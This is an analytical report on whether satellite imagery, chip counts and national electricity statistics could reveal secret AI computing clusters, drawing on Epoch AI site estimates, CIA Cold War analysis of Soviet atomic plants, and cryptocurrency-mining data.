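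Other evidence can narrow the range. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for each building's power capacity, including cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the team settled on 147 MW. Such sources are plentiful in the United States because companies have to file permits and local governments put many of them online. A team studying a secret site in an opaque state would often have only the photographs, so its estimate would have a wider margin of error.

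### Announcements compared with images at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what satellite images add to public information about two large sites. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had started building a 100 MW site in Ajman. A satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that part of the foundations was still missing, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It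 had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

Khazna overstated its progress, whereas a government with a secret project would understate its progress or report none. Satellite photographs can expose either kind of misreporting, because foundations, steel frames and roofs are visible from above during construction. Analysts can sometimes tell from an unfinished floor how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

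The second case, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already operating. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, one of 8 MW and one of about 150 MW. A third was roughly the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's later statements confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was about 200 to 500 MW, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW. The substations gave a much better estimate than the cooling equipment, but only because the utility had published the capacity of one that size.

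Photographs can also reveal on-site generation, which an energy balance can miss. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After complaints, the company removed some, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A hostile state would keep a photographer's aeroplane out of its airspace, but the Federation of American Scientists believes that satellite images could also have revealed the number of turbines.

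Generators can also be some distance from a data center, where an analyst who photographed only the data center would miss them. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

### Capacity is not consumption

Cooling units, substations and turbines show how much power a site could use. The energy balance records how much it does use, and capacity and use can differ for years. A company may install all the cooling before most of the chips arrive, or keep spare units in case some fail, and a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. Chips may also stand idle between jobs.

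Uncertainty about a data center's capacity and average use leaves a wide range of possible consumption. Take a site that Epoch AI's method puts at 1 GW. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the real capacity is between 0.71 and 1.4 GW. If the site runs on average at between 50 and 90 per cent of that capacity, it uses between 3.1 and 11 TWh a year. Someone could therefore use this site to explain a gap of either 5 or 10 TWh in a country's electricity accounts.

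Thermal images could narrow the gap, since equipment in use is warmer than idle equipment. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, describes a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released by the British company SatVu. Each pixel is 3.5 metres across. SatVu did not name the facility, but Rockdale has a well-known mine that uses about 700 MW. The company says heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly showed which parts of the site were active.

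This is good evidence that satellite images can show whether a very large site is operating, but SatVu's image did not measure the 700 MW. To calculate power from heat, an analyst would need to know how much air the fans move and how warm it is. The image instead records surface temperatures, which also depend on sun and wind. Cooling towers carry away much of their heat as water vapour, so they can look cooler than dry equipment that removes the same amount of heat. The image also would not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center of the same size.

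The supply of such images has also been uncertain. The satellite that probably took the Rockdale picture failed in December 2023. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. If it photographs the same site often enough, analysts could at least see whether activity is rising. They could also calibrate the images against data centers with published electricity use, as Climate TRACE did with power stations.

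### Whether satellites can find every site above 10 MW

Analysts knew where to look at Ajman, Memphis and Rockdale, but searching a whole country is a different task. Koopmanschap and Barten claim that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They base this partly on the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need.

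| H100-equivalents | Load | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

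A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers would look odd beside so small a building. But Abilene, which is far larger, uses air-cooled chillers instead, so the type of equipment does not always reveal a big site, although the number of units may. A government could also hide the computers inside a large factory that already has cooling towers.

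The only direct evidence is an open analysis from 2025, for which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the result does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. The program might also miss some larger sites outside the sample. For example, a program that found 20 sites out of 20 could still miss up to about 14 per cent of such sites in general, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

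The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter more in a nationwide search. If a country had 100,000 large buildings and 50 were data centers, a program that found all 50 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would list about 1,050 buildings. Only one in 21 would be a data center. Analysts would have to check the list by other means, then work out which data centers the government had already declared and which ran AI.

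People who work with the images are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. Buskirk (2016) trained programs to recognise them in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, but the Federation still describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present". Epoch AI usually starts with news stories, company statements or permits and then searches the area. It warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten propose.

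Epoch AI's coverage has nevertheless improved quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that the 13 sites Epoch AI then tracked held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI now estimates its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, its analysts also came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, however, where companies advertise their projects, so the missing share is weak evidence of how many sites an opaque state could hide.

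The cost and age of satellite images limit what a private team can search. Commercial images sharp enough to show cooling equipment start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. A team would save most of that by starting with free Sentinel-2 images, which show newly cleared land and large roofs, and buying sharper ones only for promising places. Archived images are cheaper but often out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial and satellite images to confirm American sites whose addresses were already known, and noted that some new facilities might not appear in them yet. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and may do much better, but they don't publish their results.

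Night lights add very little to such a search. A site's outdoor lamps might show up as a new point of light in a desert and prompt an analyst to order a daytime photograph, but near a town they would disappear into the surrounding glow. Their brightness would not reveal how much power the site used in either place.

All these judgements assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure rests on one analysis, and that nobody could rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 to 100 MW. A government could spread the chips over several ordinary buildings, put the cooling indoors or discharge the heat into a river. Each of these makes the project slower or more expensive, and larger sites are harder to hide. Removing 10 MW of heat without visible equipment is a modest engineering problem, but a 1 GW site would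 need a hundred times as much cooling and power.

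## Looking for electricity demand that known uses do not explain

A government can hide a building more easily than it can do without the electricity the building needs. Analysts who can't find a project in photographs might therefore look for it in the electricity accounts. They add up everything a country generates and imports, then subtract everything they can explain. What is left over is the residual:

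residual = generation + imports − exports − losses − known uses

Analysts have to estimate each sector's electricity use independently, for example by multiplying tonnes of aluminium produced by the electricity that smelters need per tonne. If they instead take known uses from the government's table of consumption by sector, the residual will be close to zero with or without a hidden project, because statisticians have already assigned every unit of electricity to a sector. Subtracting losses can also remove a secret project's consumption from the residual, because losses usually include unbilled electricity and the project may receive no bill.

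### How the errors combine

Every term has its own error. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares:

error of residual = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² + *e*²)

The letters stand for the typical errors of the five terms. The table shows an invented country with a hidden project that draws a constant 1 GW, or about 8.8 TWh a year. All figures are in TWh.

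| | True value | Typical error | Analysts' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 500.0 | 5.0 | 497.0 |
| Imports | 20.0 | 0.4 | 20.2 |
| Exports | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Losses | 30.0 | 3.0 | 32.0 |
| Known uses | 471.2 | 7.0 | 476.0 |
| Residual | 8.8 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

None of the analysts' figures is off by more than its typical error, yet together the errors hide the project, and the country seems to use slightly more electricity than it has. Analysts could just as easily detect a project that doesn't exist. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they would find a residual of 8.8 TWh or more about one year in six in a country with no hidden project. For a hidden load to be twice the typical error in the residual, it would have to use 18.2 TWh a year, which is a constant 2.1 GW.

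Most of the error in the residual comes from the estimates of known uses. If analysts knew generation exactly, the error would only fall from 9.1 to 7.6 TWh. Better satellite estimates of power station output would therefore help less than better data on how much electricity factories, shops and households use.

The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated. An analyst who slightly overestimates every industry's efficiency will find unexplained electricity year after year.

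American intelligence faced this ambiguity soon after the Second World War. The CIA's *Economic*, a report on Soviet electricity, noted that production had risen to 1.7 times its 1940 level under the post-war five-year plan, but industrial output to only 1.5 times, so electricity use per unit of industrial output had risen by about 13 per cent. Atomic energy was one possible reason, but the report listed it among several fast-growing industries that used a lot of electricity, including aluminium, magnesium and copper. Railways and farms, which had received almost no electricity in 1940 because war industries came first, were also switching to it. The two national growth figures were not enough to work out the atomic programme's share.

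### What makes a residual more informative

A sudden step is easier to interpret than a high level, because errors that stay the same from year to year cancel when analysts subtract one year's residual from the next. If *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two years:

error of the change = error of residual × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

With a correlation of 0.9, looking at the change cuts the error in the invented country from 9.1 to 4.1 TWh, and the demand from a 1 GW project that starts up all at once would be just over twice the typical error. With no correlation, looking at the change raises the error to 12.9 TWh. A government could also hide the project by adding a quarter of it each year, because an increase of 2.2 TWh would be smaller than the typical error in either case.

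Finding a sudden jump in electricity demand requires figures at regular intervals. The CIA's *Table Showing USSR Electric Power Development by Economic Regions* (1953) gave regional figures for only 1935, 1937, 1940 and 1950, because Soviet publications had too little on other years. A jump between 1940 and 1950 could have come from anything built in that decade of war and reconstruction.

Demand that stays constant day and night is another useful sign, because it raises the overnight minimum by as many megawatts as the afternoon peak. In a region whose demand falls from 4 GW in the afternoon to 2 GW before dawn, a 500 MW computing site would add 12.5 per cent to the peak and 25 per cent to the minimum. New homes and offices would mostly add to daytime use. Analysts need hourly data to see the difference, and they would still have to rule out a new smelter, which also draws power day and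 night.

Narrowing the search to a district helps even more. The 1 GW project adds less than 2 per cent to consumption in the invented country, but it would add nearly 90 per cent in a district that uses 10 TWh a year. An error of 3 per cent in the district's accounts would be only 0.3 TWh. However, there are no customs records for electricity that crosses district boundaries, so analysts need to know how much electricity the power lines carry.

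A second sign, such as large cooling equipment that no known factory explains, can separate a real load from an accounting error. Suppose one district in 20 has a suspicious residual by chance, and one in 20 has such equipment. If the two are unrelated, only one district in 400 would have both. An undeclared steelworks could also produce both, so the combination does more to rule out bad accounts than to rule out other industries.

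American officers wanted aerial photographs of Soviet atomic plants partly because one picture could provide several kinds of evidence. *Mission to Birch Woods* reports that one of them expected photographs to reveal a plant's electricity use, cooling water and size. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, who feared that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first plutonium complex. He proposed moving the site to a lake in the Urals, where the water could cool the plant without towers, and the complex was built there.

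### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

The Soviet uranium plants were unusually good targets for this kind of analysis because the early ones used an enormous amount of electricity. To make material for bombs, engineers had to raise the proportion of uranium-235 in the uranium. The early plants did this by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret article printed in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1967, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how the agency tried to measure the plants' electricity use.

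The CIA's economists estimated generation and ordinary consumption around the atomic sites, hoping the difference would be the sites' own use. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, instead traced the power stations and transmission lines that could supply each site. Their managers doubted that the two methods, even together, would ever give reliable figures.

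In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine, of the control room of the Urals electricity system in Sverdlovsk. A diagram of the network covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing. Neither man knew what the symbols meant.

Reeves began with stations he already knew something about. He recognised a hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its lines, which a Soviet trade journal had published. A British delegation had visited two other stations in 1957, one with five turbogenerators and one with eight, and two of the panels on the wall seemed to show those numbers. Over the following months he extended the work from these stations, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs and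 some pictures taken by unmanned balloons.

A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. A balloon photograph later showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. He concluded that the station existed only to supply the diffusion plant and an unidentified atomic complex near the station itself. He therefore no longer had to estimate ordinary customers' use on that part of the network, and such estimates are the largest source of error in a national residual.

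In April 1959 Reeves estimated the diffusion plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent, for the plutonium site at Kyshtym. The unidentified complex seemed to use up to 100 MW.

A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk in July 1959, and the pictures indicated that his estimate was only about 10 per cent too high. That puts the real figure at around 910 MW, well within his margin. This is impressive accuracy for an estimate from a censored photograph, but the check was itself an estimate from photographs and may have shared some of his assumptions. Lowenhaupt was also writing about his own colleagues' success.

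### From megawatts to uranium

The CIA wanted to know how much uranium the plants produced, but knowing their electricity use was not enough to determine this. Bukharin reports that by 1965 American intelligence considered its estimates of the plants' power supply reasonably accurate, but its estimates of their efficiency, and so of their output, very uncertain.

Later research shows how much efficiency mattered. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk, could deliver 0.9 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year at the end of 1957. Upgrades roughly doubled this by 1962. By Podvig's totals for the whole Soviet programme, a tonne of weapons-grade uranium took about 211,000 SWU, so the plant's potential output rose from about 4.3 to 8.5 tonnes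 a year. At his figure of 20 kg per warhead, that is enough for roughly 210 warheads a year before the upgrades and 430 after. If the upgrades left the power supply unchanged, even a perfect measurement of electricity use would have missed the increase.

The CIA also missed a change of technology. In 1957 Soviet engineers started a pilot plant at the same site to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed. It used no more than a twentieth of the electricity that diffusion needed for the same work. A full-scale plant followed. Bukharin says it was complete by 1964, while Podvig says it opened in three phases between 1964 and 1966, with a capacity of about 0.72 million SWU a year.

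The new plant would have been almost impossible to find from its electricity use. If diffusion used 910 MW to produce between 0.9 million and 1.8 million SWU, it would have needed between 360 and 730 MW to match the new plant's output. Centrifuges could do it with between 18 and 36 MW, well within Reeves's margin of error for the site, which was 150 MW either way. An American intelligence estimate of 1964 judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, partly because the Soviets already had such large diffusion plants.

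### Unexplained power near Sverdlovsk

Analysts who began with a surplus of electricity and looked for its user had less success. In 1961 American intelligence analysts searched satellite and spy-plane photographs of the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for the large amount of power available there. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the capacity of the Urals network at about 6,500 MW, with another 3,500 to 4,000 MW planned or under construction. The analysts called the search "fruitless" and found no significant new industry in the cloud-free areas.

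A hidden plant under the cloud is one explanation, but capacity is also a poor guide to consumption. Some of it may have been in reserve or built for factories that did not yet exist. A 15 per cent error in the regional figure would be 975 MW, slightly more than the whole diffusion plant used.

The photographs also showed what were probably two power lines running into a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti, where maps showed no industry that would need them. Limited information from other sources pointed to a possible chemical works, but the analysts suggested that the power might have some undisclosed purpose. Outsiders are unlikely to get a much better residual than this, because it was local and involved two separate lines. The analysts still needed a clear photograph to find out what was there.

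On the supply side, the CIA's *Capacities of Electric Power Plants* (1965) lists by region every known Soviet station of 24 MW or more. An analyst would still have had to estimate how many hours each station ran.

### Cryptocurrency mining in the United States

Cryptocurrency mining is a more recent test, and a closely comparable one because it also uses warehouses full of computers. Miners earn new coins by solving puzzles that take an enormous number of calculations. Mining is legal in the United States and electricity statistics there are good, so its electricity use should be easy to measure.

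The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) could only say that mining probably accounted for between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity use. The agency made no attempt to find it by subtracting other uses from the national total. It began with estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers the electricity use of Bitcoin miners worldwide from their combined computing power and the machines they are likely to own. For 2023 these ranged from 67 to 240 TWh. About 38 per cent of mining was in the United States in January 2022, the latest month with published figures, so the agency multiplied both ends of the range by that share:

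67 TWh × 0.38 = 25 TWh

240 TWh × 0.38 = 91 TWh

The difference between the two results equals a constant load of 7.5 GW, in a country whose miners mostly aren't hiding.

The agency also added up the maximum power use of 101 of the 137 mines it knew about, which came to 10,275 MW. If they ran at 80 per cent of that on average, they would use about 70 TWh a year, near the top of the first range. But the 80 per cent is a guess based on information from a few sites, and the total leaves out any mine the agency did not know about. Some miners also cut their consumption when electricity is expensive or the grid is under strain, so an analyst looking for perfectly constant demand would overlook them.

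Electricity records revealed much more at five small power stations in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, which had been running well below capacity before miners moved in. From 2021 their combined output rose sharply, and they used a growing share of it on site instead of sending it to the grid. But the agency knew where to look because press articles and company reports had already linked the stations to mining. Without that information, it could not have told whether the increase came from miners or from some other new customer beside the stations.

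To get better figures, the agency ordered miners to report their electricity use from February 2024. Several companies sued, and Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* says the lawsuit halted the survey. The agency later discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of mining operations as an option for the federal government.

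### Mining after the bans in China and Iran

China is a harder case because its remaining cryptocurrency miners had a reason to hide. The government banned mining in May 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and many companies moved to the United States. The U.S. Energy Information Administration mentions reports that some mining continued in China. Cambridge's estimates of where miners work put China's share at zero in July and August 2021 and at more than a fifth in September. These estimates rely on miners' internet connections, which people can disguise, so it is more likely that miners hid their location for two months than that they left the country and came back.

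National electricity figures could hardly have revealed Bitcoin mining in China. Cambridge's central estimate of the electricity used by Bitcoin mining worldwide in 2023 is 120 TWh. Even if all of that mining had been in China, it would have used only about 1.2 per cent of the country's 2025 electricity consumption. Chinese statisticians have revised a published annual total by a larger percentage, adding 1.4 per cent to the 2014 figure. Local grid companies were far better placed to find miners because they could compare a customer's meter readings with the business the customer claimed to run.

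Iran's experience shows that a power shortage is no better than a national total for measuring hidden demand. In May 2021 the government banned cryptocurrency mining for four months after blackouts in several cities, and President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85 per cent of the country's mining was unlicensed. But drought had reduced hydropower that year, and hot weather had increased air conditioning use. Officials also had an interest in blaming illegal miners for the power cuts. A grid operator can measure a shortfall without knowing who is using the power, and outsiders could not check the 85 per cent figure against meter readings.

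### Starting from a known place

Reeves and the U.S. Energy Information Administration got their best results where they already suspected a particular site. They then needed the electricity data only to estimate how much power the site used, which was a much easier task. The diffusion plant's 910 MW equalled about 14 per cent of the capacity of the Urals network, but made up most of the power on certain lines. American cryptocurrency mining may have used ten times as much power as the plant, but this was at most 2.3 per cent of the national total.

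Both also had records from individual power stations. American stations regularly report how much they generate, including what they use themselves. Reeves spent several months reconstructing the equivalent from censored publications, which was possible only because Soviet engineers liked to write about their new lines and turbines. A national total includes the same electricity but does not show its route from the generator to the user.

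Knowing how much power a site uses does not reveal its purpose. When Reeves estimated that the unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, nobody at the CIA knew what it did. Lowenhaupt writes that the Soviet Union was making and storing nuclear weapons there. According to Bukharin, the site had also enriched uranium until the late 1950s. Because the same site used the electricity throughout, a steady reading would not have shown when its work changed.

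## How AI power demand compares with the errors in national statistics

Analysts who don't already suspect a particular site have to start from published totals, where a hidden project can stand out only if it uses more electricity than the possible error in the total. China, which has the world's largest total, used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, according to China Information News (2026), a newspaper that the statistics bureau supervises. That is more than double US consumption, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026).

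### Hidden clusters as shares of electricity use

An H100 AI chip draws 700 watts by itself, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The rest of the server and the cooling bring the total to at least 1 kW per chip. At 1 kW, a cluster (a group of chips that work together) of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW and uses 0.0876 TWh a year if it never switches off. On the same basis, a cluster of 100,000 draws 100 MW and uses 0.876 TWh a year, and a cluster of one million draws 1 GW and uses 8.76 TWh.

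The table shows these amounts as shares of annual electricity use. The totals for China and for Shanghai, a province-level city, are official. Shanghai used 208.9 TWh in 2025, according to the city's annual power report, 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026). The totals for Russia, Iran and North Korea are round working figures. North Korea's is the least certain, because outsiders have to estimate it.

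| | Yearly use (TWh) | 10 MW cluster | 100 MW cluster | 1 GW cluster | Load equal to 1% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 11.8 GW |
| Russia | about 1,200 | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 1.4 GW |
| Iran | about 350 | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.4 GW |
| Shanghai | 208.9 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.24 GW |
| North Korea | about 25 | 0.35% | 3.5% | 35% | 0.03 GW |

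If each chip needs 1.3 kW, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes, every share rises by 30 per cent. A 20 per cent error in one of the round totals would shift that country's shares by a similar amount. Neither change matters much when the rows differ by factors of ten or more.

A 10 MW cluster in China would be too small to show up in the national electricity total even if that total had no errors. China publishes the total to the nearest 0.1 TWh, and such a cluster uses slightly less than that in a year. A 1 GW cluster that started up on 1 January 2025 would have raised that year's growth in electricity use by 0.09 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.1-point steps in which the government publishes growth.

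### The load that a 1 per cent error would hide

To convert a percentage error into a constant load, multiply it by annual use and divide by 8.76:

10,368 TWh × 0.01 ÷ 8.76 = 11.8 GW

China's annual electricity total is roughly 10,000 TWh, so a 1 per cent error equals an average of 11.4 GW. That could hide the power demand of nearly 12 million H100-equivalents.

An error of about 1 per cent is realistic for China, whose statisticians later raised the published totals for 2014 and 2018 by 1.4 and 0.6 per cent. The same percentages of China's electricity use in 2025 equal constant loads of 16.6 GW and 7.1 GW. These revisions cover only the mistakes that the statisticians found and corrected.

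A 1 GW project is at least twice the typical error only if that error is no more than 0.04 per cent in China, 0.4 per cent in Russia, 1.2 per cent in Iran and 2 per cent in Shanghai. These limits apply to the error in the whole residual, which is normally larger than the error in the supply figure alone.

Using yearly changes instead of levels removes only part of the error. If the errors in successive years have a correlation of 0.9, a 1 per cent error in the level becomes an error in the change of about 0.45 per cent of the level, which in China is still 5.3 GW. Ordinary growth also added about 494 TWh to China's demand in 2025, as much as 56 clusters of 1 GW each would use.

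A 1 GW cluster would take about a third of North Korea's electricity, so it could hardly run on the public grid without causing shortages. A 10 MW cluster is more plausible, but it would use only 0.35 per cent of the country's electricity, well within the error of any outside estimate. If the working figure of 25 TWh is wrong by a tenth, the error equals a load of nearly 300 MW.

Iran falls in between. A 1 GW cluster would use 2.5 per cent of Iran's electricity, which might show up in good statistics. But Iran also has unlicensed cryptocurrency miners, who use the same kind of warehouse and whose consumption the government could only estimate.

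### How many chips could be missing

The supply of chips, like electricity, limits the size of a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips might be available for one. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

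A million chips would draw about 1 GW. It would take 12 million, more than half of all the chips in the count, to equal a 1 per cent error in China's electricity total. If all 20.2 million were in China and ran continuously at 1 kW each, they would use 177 TWh a year, or 1.7 per cent of the country's electricity.

The bound is loose. "About a million" is a judgement about how far further tracing would get, and the real number could be two or three times higher. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't reveal where it is, so a company with well-documented purchases could still put some of its chips in an undeclared building. Scher and his co-authors think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025, which would draw between 100 MW and 1 GW. Some of these may be among the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, so adding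 the two figures could count some chips twice.

A pessimistic case, in which all 4.5 million untraced chips are in a single secret Chinese project, avoids most of these uncertainties. The project would draw 4.5 GW and use 39 TWh a year, which is 0.38 per cent of Chinese electricity use and less than the smaller of the two revisions. Chip counts therefore limit the possible size of a hidden Chinese project far more tightly than the electricity total does. This could change as factories make more chips, although newer chips also do more computing per watt.

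### What China's data centers use

China's energy regulator reports electricity use by internet data services, a category close to data center consumption. The category used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 40.8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). That is an average load of 12.2 GW over the period's 7,296 hours. The category made up 1.0 per cent of national electricity use, so a 1 per cent error in the national total would be as large as the whole category.

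The official figure doesn't separate AI from other computing such as video streaming and online shopping. It probably leaves out many of the computer rooms that banks, factories and universities run on their own, since statisticians would normally count those under the owner's main business. Wider definitions give different growth rates. Huanqiu's *年用电量首超10万亿度 展现中国经济发展活力* (2026) reports that electricity use by information transmission, software and information technology services together rose 17.0 per cent in 2025.

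Outsiders can also estimate the AI share from the number of chips. At 1 to 1.3 kW each, the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China draw between 1.1 and 1.5 GW. Adding a million smuggled H100s, the top of the range in the draft treaty, raises the upper figure to 2.8 GW.

A third estimate starts from the official total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that less than 20 per cent of data center power went to AI. If that share applied to China's internet data services in 2026, AI would account for at most 2.4 GW. But the estimate is not specific to China, and AI's share has very likely grown since 2024.

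These estimates of declared and semi-declared AI demand range from 1.1 to 2.8 GW. An analyst who subtracted the wrong one could be off by up to 1.7 GW, enough to miss a cluster of more than a million chips or infer one that doesn't exist.

More open countries rely on estimates too. The figure of 176 TWh for American data centers in 2023 is a national laboratory's estimate rather than a metered total, and a 10 per cent error in it would equal 2 GW of average demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, with a 70 per cent confidence interval. That range is probably too low, because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. There is therefore no accurate American or European count from which to estimate how many data centers China should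 have.

A growing official category also makes it easier to hide a project without falsifying any total. Internet data services used about 26 TWh more in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. A new 1 GW cluster would have used 7.3 TWh of that increase. Its operator could hide the cluster's purpose by registering it as an ordinary cloud computing business. The electricity would still appear in the right total and category, so the residual would be zero.

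### Why Chinese electricity grew faster than GDP

China's electricity use grew faster than its economy for much of the 2020s, so this pattern alone may not be a sign of a hidden consumer. A June issue of China Information News (2026) gives average GDP growth of 5.4 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. In Huanqiu's *全球首次!中国10万亿用电量背后的新动能* (2026), republished from the Beijing News, Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, says electricity demand has grown by over 6 per cent a year in recent years. The same article gives electricity use of 5,919.8 TWh for 2016, which implies average growth of 6.4 per cent a year up to 2025.

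The difference adds up quickly. If electricity use grew by only 6 per cent a year for five years and GDP by 5.4, then by 2025 the country was using about 2.9 per cent more electricity than if the two had grown together:

(1.06 ÷ 1.054)⁵ = 1.029

That is roughly 290 TWh, or a constant load of 33 GW. A hidden AI project would need 33 million H100-equivalents to account for the gap, well over Epoch AI's count of frontier AI chips worldwide.

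The switch from other fuels to electricity explains much of the difference. Total energy use, which includes coal, oil and gas, grew by 4.4 per cent a year over the same period, more slowly than GDP. When a driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one and travels just as far, oil use falls and electricity use rises. Such switching can make electricity use grow faster than the economy even when total energy use does not.

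The regulator's figures for the first ten months of 2026 show how much particular uses have grown. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the totals and growth rates that etnet reports.

| Use | Jan–Oct 2026 (TWh) | Growth on a year earlier | Change (TWh) | As a constant load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech and equipment manufacturing | 1,072.9 | 8.5% | +84 | +11.5 GW |
| Vehicle charging and battery swapping | 150.0 | 55.9% | +54 | +7.4 GW |
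| Internet data services | 89.2 | 40.8% | +26 | +3.5 GW |
| Households | 1,342.7 | −0.8% | −11 | −1.5 GW |
| Whole country | 8,944.2 | 3.7% | +319 | +44 GW |

Vehicle charging alone added more than seven times the demand of a million-chip cluster. Xinhua's *Çin'de elektrikli araç şarjında elektrik tüketimi ekimde yüzde 59,4 arttı* (2026) reports that electric and other new-energy vehicles made up 64.3 per cent of new car sales in October 2026, which is consistent with this growth. A rough forecast of the added charging demand could easily be wrong by a seventh, an error as large as the cluster's demand.

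Manufacturing added even more, partly because of AI. 丁 reports in *2025年全社会用电量超10万亿千瓦时,意味着什么?* that a chip factory in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, used over 43 per cent more electricity in 2025 as AI applications raised demand for semiconductors. Makers of computers, communications equipment and other electronics in Jiangsu used more than 50 TWh that year, overtaking the province's steel and chemical industries. An analyst who noticed a new constant load there might therefore mistake a factory meeting AI demand for a secret AI cluster.

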